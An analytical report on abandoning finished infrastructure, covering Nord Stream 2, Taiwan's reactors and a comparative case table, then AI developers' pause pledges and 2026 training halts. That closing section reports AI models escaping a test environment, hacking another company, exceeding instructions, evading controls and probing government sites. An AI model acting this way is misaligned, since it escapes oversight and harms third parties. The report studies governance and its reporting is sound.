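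The economy minister, Robert Habeck, argued that Germany was safe from claims for damages because the pipeline could never have operated without certification. Lawyers were divided. Wiegand Laubenstein, a former judge, thought the procedure ruled out damages so long as a negative assessment followed. Gabriel Lentner, a legal scholar in Austria, thought Germany's liability would depend on how it justified the decision, and expected the company to wait for the new assessment before suing.

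Reuters expected that assessment within three months, but it seems never to have appeared. In June 2025 the government told members of parliament that the certification procedure was still dormant (Deutscher Bundestag, *Energiesicherheit im Kontext der Pipeline Nord Stream 2*, 2025). Germany has therefore never formally refused the certificate, much as the FCC never ruled on the Hong Kong branch of the Pacific Light cable.

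### What had changed in four months

In its October assessment, the ministry concluded that certification did not threaten gas supplies to Germany or the EU. DW's *Germany* (2021) reports that the ministry had first consulted eight other countries, including Poland and the three Baltic states. By then, European gas cost five times as much as at the start of the year. Earlier that month, the Polish gas company PGNiG had said the state of the market proved the pipeline's risks.

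Nobody outside government can check how the ministry weighed those objections, because it classified the assessment. When a member of the public asked for a copy, the ministry refused in its *Widerspruchsbescheid zum Bescheid vom 26.01.2022* (BMWK, 2022). It acknowledged that the assessment contained political as well as factual judgements, and worried that publishing it would put the government under heavy political pressure. The ministry attributed the withdrawal to the situation on the gas market and to Russia's breach of international law in recognising two breakaway "People's Republics" in eastern Ukraine.

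The first of these was only partly new. Gazprom had been sending less gas than usual for about six months, so there were already warning signs in October, though European stocks had since fallen to record lows for the time of year. Russia's recognition of the two regions was new, but it was an act against Ukraine, and the legal test concerned gas supplies to Germany and the EU. Habeck connected the two by saying that a reassessment would consider Russia's aggression as well as Gazprom's behaviour. That seems fair, since a government willing to break one set of agreements with its neighbours may break others. The minister had also changed since October, when Peter Altmaier, a conservative, sent the original assessment. Habeck belonged to the Greens, who had always opposed the pipeline.

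Events soon discredited the October finding. Gazprom began cutting deliveries through Nord Stream 1 in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August, blaming sanctions that it said prevented turbine repairs. On 26 August European gas prices reached a record of nearly €320 a megawatt-hour, according to S&P Global (2025), four times the price on the day Germany halted Nord Stream 2. Because Europe already depended on Russia's older pipelines, refusing Nord Stream 2 came too late to prevent the 2022 gas crisis, though it kept that dependence from growing.

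### From suspension to ban

| Date | What happened | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2022 | Germany withdrew its assessment | A new favourable assessment, then certification |
| 23 February 2022 | The United States sanctioned the owner | A decision by the American president |
| 26 September 2022 | Explosions wrecked one of the two lines | Repairs on the seabed |
| 2025 | The EU banned transactions involving the pipeline | A change of EU sanctions policy |
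| 2026 | The EU passed a law ending Russian gas imports | A new EU law |

The American sanctions stopped anyone who dealt in dollars from doing business with Nord Stream 2 AG. They may also have protected Germany, because the company would find it harder to blame the German government for losses the sanctions would have caused anyway.

The explosions on 26 September destroyed both lines of Nord Stream 1 and one line of Nord Stream 2. (MarineLink's *Nord Stream 2 Challenges EU's Russian Gas Phase-Out in Court* (2026), a Reuters report, mistakenly dates them to August.) Swedish investigators confirmed sabotage. Media reports have pointed to a pro-Ukrainian group, but Kyiv denies involvement. The surviving line of Nord Stream 2 could carry about 27.5 billion cubic metres a year, assuming the two lines had equal capacity. In June 2026 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said it could start pumping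 gas "tomorrow".

Early in 2025 Denmark gave the pipeline's owner, Nord Stream 2 AG, permission for preservation work that would probably include sealing the broken ends and protecting the pipe against seawater. Later that year the EU forbade its companies to take part in completing, operating, maintaining or using either Nord Stream pipeline, or in financing any of this. The Czech customs service, Celní správa, published guidance on the ban in *Nord Stream and Nord Stream 2 Transaction Ban* (2026). It allows companies to watch the pipes for security purposes, but not to send a remote-controlled vehicle to check whether they still work unless a national authority approves it as strictly necessary to prevent harm to safety, the environment or fishing.

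Besides keeping the pipeline closed, the ban stops European companies from maintaining it for future use. The pipeline may therefore decay as the plants at Zwentendorf and Barnwell did, even though its owner still wants to use it.

The import law goes further, requiring all Russian gas imports to end by late 2027. A working pipeline is of little use to Gazprom if nobody in the EU may buy the gas. The law is also politically harder to undo than the sanctions. Every member state must agree to adopt or renew EU sanctions, so a single government could let them lapse. The EU passed the import law with a reinforced majority, over the opposition of Hungary and Slovakia, and neither could repeal it alone.

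### Attempts to bring it back

In early 2025, as the United States pressed for an end to the war, newspapers reported several efforts to revive the pipeline. According to the *Financial Times*, Matthias Warnig, who ran the pipeline's parent company until 2023, had approached the new American administration through American investors. One investor, Stephen Lynch, wanted to buy the pipeline. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, suggested in March that talks were under way.

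The new German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised that May to do "everything" to keep Nord Stream 2 from operating. But his government told parliament in June that German investment screening did not cover a purchase of the pipeline, because the operating company is Swiss. The government now wants to tighten the investment law, but its best protection is still that any new owner would need the missing certificate to operate the pipeline.

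Reuters reported on 8 October 2026 that Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, had discussed an American investor for the Nord Stream pipelines with Kirill Dmitriev, an adviser to Putin. One source thought a deal was unlikely in the medium term, according to Meduza's summary of the report, *US, Russia discuss possibility of selling gas to Europe via Nord Stream* (2026). The White House denied any recent specific discussions, according to h.ua's Ukrainian summary, *Кушнер і Дмитрієв обговорювали залучення американського інвестора до «Північного потоку»* (2026), and the German economy ministry said the government would not approve a restart. Trump could ease American sanctions but not the European measures.

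### What the owner has claimed

On 5 November 2026, Nord Stream 2 AG lost for good its oldest case, which concerned the 2019 change to the gas rules. The company had argued that it was entitled to a transition period or compensation because it had invested before the rules changed. *Nord Stream 2 förlorar i EU-domstolen* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice rejected this because EU institutions had never given the company precise and unconditional assurances that the rules would not apply, and for years there had been signs that they would. The lower court had also found that the company could have foreseen the problem, as OE Digital's *EU Court Rejects Nord Stream 2 Challenge to Gas Legislation* reports, and Barnwell's owners had lost on much the same point.

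The ruling makes little practical difference while the pipeline is closed. A second case, filed on 27 April 2026, could matter more. In it, the company asks the EU's General Court to annul the import law, arguing that the law deprives the owner of any commercial use of the pipeline, which is "de facto expropriation" without compensation. The company also argues that the law is actually a sanction, so it needed the consent of every member state. If the court accepted that argument, it would annul the ban even if the owner had no right to compensation.

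Zwentendorf's owners made a similar expropriation argument in Austria's Constitutional Court and lost. That ruling does not bind EU judges, but the company will also find it hard to show how much of its loss the import law caused. When the law passed, the pipeline had no certificate, one of its lines was broken, and American and EU sanctions already blocked its use.

Owners cannot count on insurance for the damage either. In July 2026 a London judge ruled that insurers need not pay for the explosions (Tahir, 2026, *Judge rules Nord Stream insurers do not need to pay out*). The insurers had argued that the sabotage was an act of war by a government. The case concerned Nord Stream 1, whose owner is a separate company and has to bear a loss of about €580 million.

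### What the European companies lost

In March 2022, Uniper wrote off the full €987 million it was owed, made up of €695 million it had lent and €292 million in interest. If the other four lenders had lent and lost the same amounts, the five companies together lost about €4.9 billion, including about €3.5 billion they had paid out. That €3.5 billion is 37% of the pipeline's €9.5 billion cost, so the usual statement that they financed half of the pipeline probably counts what they had agreed to lend.

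Gazprom bore the rest of the losses. Within days of the American sanctions, its subsidiary considered filing for insolvency, but it avoided bankruptcy by reaching a settlement with its creditors in 2025, so Gazprom still owns the pipeline. The German government was not a party to the settlement and paid no compensation for the halt. However, it took over Uniper after the halt, so the public now owns one of the companies that lost money.

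### How much restraint did Germany show?

Germany gave up less than the pipeline's $11 billion cost suggests. Most of the direct loss fell on the Russian state and on companies outside Germany. Germany also lost none of the gas it was receiving, because the existing pipelines could carry more than Gazprom had contracted to deliver. It kept buying gas through Nord Stream 1 until Gazprom stopped the flow. Under the decision rule, V was low for Germany in early 2022 and H had just risen sharply, so stopping the project required little sacrifice.

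Germany did take some risk in halting the pipeline's certification. Monthly gas contracts rose by €8 to almost €80 a megawatt-hour after the announcement, though part of the rise may have been due to Russia's recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk. Germany's gas stocks were also low, and Russia could have retaliated in the middle of winter. Germany acted before the EU and the United States had announced their joint sanctions. It did roughly what it had promised in July 2021, when critics had doubted that it would.

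Germany acted late. Russia had annexed Crimea before construction began, and as recently as December 2021 Scholz had opposed linking the pipeline's permit to the crisis over Ukraine. But there was a respectable reason to wait, because the threat to block the pipeline could restrain Russia only while Russia still hoped to open it. Cancelling Nord Stream 2 in 2021 would have given up that leverage. The United States had used the START treaty as similar leverage to get the Krasnoyarsk radar demolished.

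But Germany did little to make this threat believable. On 7 February 2022, at a joint appearance with Scholz, Biden said that an invasion would mean the end of Nord Stream 2. Scholz promised only that the two countries would act together. Moscow's response was muted when Germany carried out the threat two weeks later, and OSW judged from this that the decision had come as a surprise. Russia might have invaded even if it had believed the threat, since Putin evidently wanted Ukraine more than the pipeline.

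## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares ten decisions to give up finished or partly finished technology. It counts the American, British and German removals of Huawei equipment separately, because the three governments acted on different terms.

| Case | State when stopped | Risk | Who decided | Owner | Who paid | Substitute | Physical fate | Did it hold? |
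|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Finished, never run | Safety | Voters, then parliament | Public utilities | Utilities and federal government | Coal plant, built later | Mothballed, then stripped for parts | Yes |
| Shoreham, 1989 | Finished, tested at up to 5% | Safety | New York State and the owner, by agreement | Private utility | Mostly customers, partly shareholders | Existing oil and gas plants | Dismantled | Yes |
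| Barnwell, 1977 | 30–40% complete by cost | Security | President and nuclear regulator | Private companies | Mostly the owners | Fresh uranium, coal | Equipment sold, shell left standing | Policy reversed in 1981, but plant never opened |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1989 | Nearly complete | Security | Soviet leaders, under American pressure | Soviet state | Soviet state | None for 28 years | Demolished | Yes |
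| South African bombs, 1990 | Six complete, one partly built | Security | President | State | State | None, but the threat was fading | Dismantled, uranium kept | Yes |
| Pacific Light's Hong Kong branch, 2020 | Laid but unused | Security | Owners, after security agencies objected | Mainly a Chinese-owned company | Mainly its Chinese parent | Other cables and branches | Left on the seabed | So far |
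| Huawei and ZTE, United States, 2020 | In use | Security | Congress and the FCC | Carriers | Taxpayers | Other suppliers | Removal under way | So far, but late |
| Huawei, Britain, 2020 | In use | Security | Government | Carriers | Carriers and their customers | Other suppliers | Removal due by end of 2027 | So far |
| Huawei and ZTE, Germany, 2024 | In use | Security | Government, by contract | Carriers | Carriers | Other suppliers | Base stations stay for now | So far, and may get stricter |
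| Nord Stream 2, 2022 | Finished, never used | Security | Government | Russian state company | Owner and five European lenders | Older pipelines, shipped gas | One line wrecked, one idle | So far |

### Missing approvals and missing customers

Zwentendorf, Barnwell, the Hong Kong branch and Nord Stream 2 all lacked an operating approval when they were stopped, and none has received one since. Shoreham is a near match because its owner agreed to sell two months before the plant received its full-power licence. Including Shoreham, this group makes up five of the ten cases, or five of eight if the Huawei decisions count as one. The Soviet and South African governments didn't need anyone's permission to use what they owned, and the telecom carriers were already running their equipment.

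If a project still needs an approval, a government can stop it without formally refusing that approval, as happened with the Hong Kong branch and Nord Stream 2. Lacking an approval also weakens the owner's claim to compensation. LILCO, which was close to getting its licence, did far better on compensation than the owners of Zwentendorf and Barnwell.

But an asset without an approval usually has no customers either, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Shoreham and the Krasnoyarsk radar help separate the two. LILCO went through with the sale of Shoreham after winning the licence, and the Soviet Union never needed a licence for its radar, but nobody depended on either asset. Nobody depended on South Africa's bombs either, at least in the sense that no household or business used them. In all, seven of the ten assets had no customers, so the lack of customers fits the cases better than the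 lack of approvals.

The three exceptions are the Huawei decisions, which are also by far the slowest. An unopened reactor or pipeline is out of service from the day somebody refuses to start it, whereas each telecom removal takes more than five years from decision to completion. Governments seem able to stop a project faster when it has no customers yet, while the lack of an approval mainly affects how much they have to pay.

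### Something to use instead

Eight of the ten decisions left people with a substitute. The Krasnoyarsk radar was an exception, because Russia had a gap in its warning system until 2017. South Africa also had nothing to replace its bombs, but its government had come to believe it no longer needed them.

Substitutes are easy to find with hindsight, so eight out of ten is less impressive than it sounds. Austria's coal-fired replacement for Zwentendorf came only after the vote. Substitutes also do little to explain when states stopped, since Germany supported Nord Stream 2 for years although it had other sources of gas. Having an alternative made it easier to stop, but governments still needed a reason.

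### Who bore the loss

If taxpayers count as outsiders, the loss fell on outsiders every time, since ministers never pay for a reactor themselves. That version of the explanation would fit any case, so it is not very informative. A stricter test is whether the cost came out of the decision-maker's budget.

By that standard, others bore most of the loss in six cases: Shoreham, Barnwell, the Hong Kong branch, Nord Stream 2, and the British and German removals of Huawei equipment. The Soviet and South African governments bore their own losses, and Congress is paying the American carriers. Austrian voters are the clearest exception, because they owned Zwentendorf through their federal and provincial governments.

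### Alarming events

Alarming events are so common that almost any decision will have followed one, so explaining a decision by a recent shock requires a time limit. With a limit of six months, three cases fit. Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine the day before Germany halted Nord Stream 2. The American export rules that undermined Huawei's chip supply came two months before Britain's ban. In South Africa, the Cold War was ending in the months before de Klerk closed the weapons programme. That last shock was good news, and it worked by making the bombs less valuable rather than by making them look more dangerous.

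Extending the limit to three years adds Barnwell, given up after India's nuclear test, and Shoreham, given up after Chernobyl. Zwentendorf still doesn't fit, because Austria voted before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. No single event explains the timing at Krasnoyarsk either, as the United States had been complaining about it since 1983.

Shocks may do more to entrench a decision than to cause it. Chernobyl entrenched Austria's decision, and the Chinese telecom break-ins apparently entrenched the American removal programme.

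### Disputes that the owner won

The table includes only cases where somebody gave up the asset or agreed to. This is a serious problem for all four explanations, because the same circumstances may be just as common among projects that went ahead.

A table of abandoned assets alone can't show whether lacking an operating approval made governments more likely to give an asset up. Suppose governments argued over 100 finished assets and gave up ten, five of which lacked an approval. If 50 of the 100 lacked one, governments gave up 10% of the assets in each group, and the approval made no difference. If only 20 lacked one, governments gave up 25% of the assets without an approval (5 of 20) and about 6% of those with one (5 of 80), so the approval mattered a great deal.

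Nobody seems to have compiled the full list of 100, but we have a rough idea of its length for evacuation disputes. The NRC, answering questions about emergency planning, counted about 70 licensed American reactor sites with approved plans and acknowledged that many of them were difficult to evacuate in some way. Local governments refused to cooperate at hardly any of these sites, but the number suggests that a difficult evacuation alone rarely stops a reactor.

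The Seabrook reactor, on the New Hampshire coast, is the closest comparison with Shoreham. It had cost $5.1 billion by late 1987, close to Shoreham's $5.6 billion. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up*, 140,000 people lived within ten miles, and in summer as many as 70,000 crowded the nearby beaches. Six towns in the emergency zone were in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to file evacuation plans for them because he thought safe evacuation was impossible.

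Massachusetts had the same veto as Suffolk County and lost it in the same way. In November 1987 the NRC voted 4–1 to consider an evacuation plan drafted by the Seabrook plant's owners in place of the state's, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Lifts Key License Delay for A-Plant* reported. Two years later, a federal licensing board found the plans adequate. Seabrook got its full-power licence in March 1990, began commercial operation that August and is still running. Massachusetts went to court, but according to an NRC account of the ruling, the judges rejected all but one of the challengers' arguments.

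Shoreham received the same kind of licence eleven months before Seabrook, so licensing does not explain why only one of them opened. The important difference was that New York could buy LILCO out and offered it acceptable terms. Massachusetts could not take over Seabrook because the plant was in New Hampshire, and New Hampshire, which might have been able to, did not try.

Japan needed American consent to reprocess American-origin fuel, so President Carter effectively had a veto over its reprocessing plant at Tokai. He let the plant start despite American fears about its plutonium, less than five months after stopping Barnwell.

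Carter stopped Barnwell but let Tokai operate. Tokai was finished and Barnwell was not, and Japan had fewer alternatives to nuclear power than the United States, which fits the idea that substitutes matter. The outcome is harder to square with the idea that governments readily impose losses on foreigners, which would have made Tokai the easier plant to stop. Blocking Tokai would have damaged relations with an ally, so losses are easier to impose on foreigners only if they have no good way to retaliate.

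### How much ten cases can prove

Hand-picked cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that governments never abandon something as expensive as a finished nuclear plant. Zwentendorf shows that a country can give up a finished plant without first suffering or seeing a reactor disaster. Shoreham shows that an owner can give up a plant even when it has a full licence.

The cases cannot show how often this happens, or how likely it is in the next dispute. The ten cases are also not independent, because the Hong Kong branch and the three Huawei decisions came out of the same Western dispute with China. Merging the Huawei decisions leaves eight cases, five of which had missing approvals. If those eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The real uncertainty is larger because they are not a random sample.

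Some cases are also missing because they are still secret. A government can privately persuade an owner to drop a project, and South Africa might never have disclosed its bombs if inspectors had not become suspicious.

### Taiwan, where stopping did not settle the matter

No owner in the table has brought an asset back into use after giving it up. This makes the decisions look more durable than they are, because anyone choosing examples of abandoned technology would tend to leave out a stop that lasted only a year.

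Taiwan began building two 1,350-megawatt reactors at Lungmen, its fourth nuclear power station, in 1999. A new government under the anti-nuclear Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) cancelled the project when it was a third complete, but work resumed the following year after a legal challenge, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Taiwan*.

The second stop has lasted. In 2014, when the first reactor was almost complete, former DPP chairman Lin I-hsiung went on hunger strike against the plant. President Ma Ying-jeou's party, the Kuomintang (KMT), has traditionally supported nuclear power, but his government announced that April that it would mothball the reactor. The state utility Taipower sealed it in July 2015, protecting the equipment so that a later government could use it. The project had cost almost NT$300 billion, or $9.9 billion.

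That option did not last long. In February 2019 Taipower ruled out starting the plant, saying the work would take six or seven years and that General Electric no longer made many of the parts, which were already about 20 years old. A month later the head of the nuclear regulator told the legislature that it would take ten years and up to NT$70 billion (Taipei Times, 2019), nearly a quarter of what the project had already cost. Both worked under a DPP government that wanted no more nuclear power, so they may have leaned towards high estimates, but the missing parts were a real obstacle.

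In December 2021, 52.84% of voters opposed opening Lungmen and 47.16% supported it, according to Taiwan Insight's *Taiwan's Referendums Defeated* (2021). To pass, the referendum also needed Yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, and it fell more than a million votes short.

Meanwhile, the DPP was closing the six working reactors. It had to do little, because their 40-year licences were expiring one after another between 2018 and 2025. In a 2018 referendum, 59.5% of voters chose to remove the 2025 phase-out deadline from the electricity law, but two months later the economy minister announced that there would still be no extensions or restarts. The phase-out continued without a legal deadline because each reactor still needed a new approval and the government did not want to grant one.

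Taiwan's nuclear phase-out began to lose political support just as it was being completed. In May 2025, days before the last reactor closed at the Maanshan plant, the opposition-controlled legislature allowed operators to apply to run reactors for another 20 years. That August, Taiwan held a referendum on restarting Maanshan if regulators found it safe. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports that 74% voted yes, but turnout was just under 30%, so the Yes side fell about 660,000 votes short of the required quarter of the electorate.

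On 28 November 2026, Taiwan voted by 7,434,677 to 4,557,768 to end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The Yes share, 62%, was lower than in 2025, but this time the referendum took place on the same day as local elections. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) puts turnout at 62.79%, more than double the previous year's, and explains that a change in the law allowed the two votes to be held together.

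Like Austria's vote, this one is hard to read as a careful judgement about nuclear power. Huang Wei-hao, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), saw little mention of the subject during the campaign and thought the KMT wanted to bring out its supporters for the local elections. The question was also loaded, since it presented nuclear power as a way to revitalise the economy.

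Still, the DPP had started to change its mind before the vote, mainly because of problems with the substitutes for nuclear power. The Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* reports that renewables supplied 13.1% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 instead of the planned 20%, and imported gas supplied 47.8%. Nearly a third of the gas came from Qatar. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, most of that supply was at risk, and Taiwan had only 11 days of gas in reserve. Electricity demand from chip factories and AI was also rising. In March, President Lai Ching-te of the DPP announced plans to restart two of the three closed plants, Maanshan and Kuosheng.

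The physical state of each plant narrowed his choice. Taipower's assessment ruled out the oldest plant, Chinshan, largely because workers had already dismantled most of its important generating equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Restart of two Taiwanese plants feasible, ministry says*. Engineers were still maintaining everything at Maanshan to operating standards and had kept up the safety systems at Kuosheng. This resembles the difference between dismantling and mothballing in the worked example, although Chinshan's reactors were also the same type as those in the Fukushima disaster.

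Even after the referendum, the government says that before any restart it must be sure of safety, have a solution for the waste and see a social consensus. The nuclear regulator finished reviewing the Maanshan restart plan in September, but World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that Taipower still has to carry out safety inspections and submit another report. The economy minister has said the plant could run again as soon as 2028. Neither of the two restart plans includes Lungmen.

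## Promises to pause or withdraw AI systems

Unlike the builders of the reactors, the cable and the pipeline, several AI developers have promised to give up their technology if it proves too dangerous. The two best-known American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each halted part of their training for safety reasons since July 2026.

### The money at stake

Developers seldom publish what it costs to train a frontier model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that training runs under way at the time cost about $1 billion, and that he expected some to cost $10 billion or more by about 2027. A leading model today has therefore probably cost billions of dollars, though this estimate relies on his 2024 forecast.

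In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion combined that year, mostly on data centres and their chips. That is over a hundred times what the Shoreham reactor cost, before adjusting for inflation.

A company that shelves one model keeps its data centres and can use the same chips to train another model or run older ones for customers. It loses what it spent on the training run and whatever the model would have earned. A long halt to all frontier training would cost much more, since companies bought many of their chips for that training.

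### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was a little less direct. Under that wording, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

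Other companies followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledged to pause development of systems that reached the top risk tier, "critical", until it had better controls. In April 2025 the company added an exception to the framework, saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's safety requirements may therefore depend on what its least careful competitor does.

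On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model was safe. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company would respond more flexibly and no longer tie itself to the mast, a metaphor close to what this report calls tying hands.

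Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, and includes an appendix on competitors. Anthropic reportedly still promised to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It had amended the policy three more times by 26 May.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. But the policy had always been voluntary, and Anthropic could change it by publishing a new version.

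### From a promise to stop to a request for brakes

In June 2026 Anthropic called on frontier developers to build a way to slow down or pause together. Its main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster than people can manage the results. Its model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily on its own, but thought this would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going.

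This was a request for a coordinated pause, with agreed rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. According to The Next Web, the request did not include an explicit offer to stop if rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic planned to hold talks with policymakers, researchers and other companies. No other developer had agreed to the idea at that point.

On 28 July, staff at several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered more than 1,200 signatures. The signers, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet, but they wanted the option of a pause later. Peter Wildeford of the AI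 Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought extra time had become more useful since 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

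In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise is broader than the one Anthropic dropped in February, but it has no threshold that an outsider could check.

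RogerDearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a bad outcome more likely. But every developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation, and they can't all be right.

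Other critics think Amodei gave up on a pause too soon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

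On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted

The halts in 2026 affected different stages of AI development. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

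| Began | Developer | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| By August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not announced |
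| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

The first halt followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the halt.

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities and told the White House it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

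OpenAI's Astra model came close to directly testing the company's pledge. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" tier in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused many of the jobs involving Astra until they met stricter security rules, but let others continue under those rules. It reported that its response took substantial resources and greatly delayed its research. New automated monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking.

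In September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after several incidents in which its AI systems had gone beyond their instructions or evaded its controls. The company said it would start again "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again.

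OpenAI resumed training after six days. The public learned of this only on 23 October, three weeks later, from an announcement covered in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI spent the pause tightening security and testing its defences. Its condition for restarting left the decision entirely to the company, so nobody outside could say whether six days was long enough.

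Three days after that pause began, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Of these halts, this is the most like refusing to start a finished plant, although OpenAI called it a delay.

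Anthropic's halt was a precaution. Amodei said no incident had caused it and that the company wanted better alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and better protection for its model weights. It moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work. It continued smaller-scale research. Amodei expected this research to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch.

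Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His estimate is much shorter than six weeks because research continues and one pre-training run is only part of what makes AI more capable.

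Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that a whistleblower could expose a false public claim. Evaluators with access to the company's schedule could settle the question, and Anthropic says it has begun working with some.

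Anthropic also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The rule is an experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Even so, the waiting period could matter more than the six-week delay, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that a two-week wait for each model, kept up while AI progress accelerates, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He describes these as middle estimates with wide uncertainty.

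### Who can order a model withdrawn

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can negotiate with the company and accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

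The power applies to the European market. A company could obey an order while keeping the model's weights, selling access elsewhere and using the model in its own research.

The United States has no equivalent law, but its government has already forced two models off the market temporarily. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls before restoring it. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Nolan describes these interventions as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency. They show that a government can quickly take a finished frontier model out of use, even one with paying customers, at least for a few weeks.

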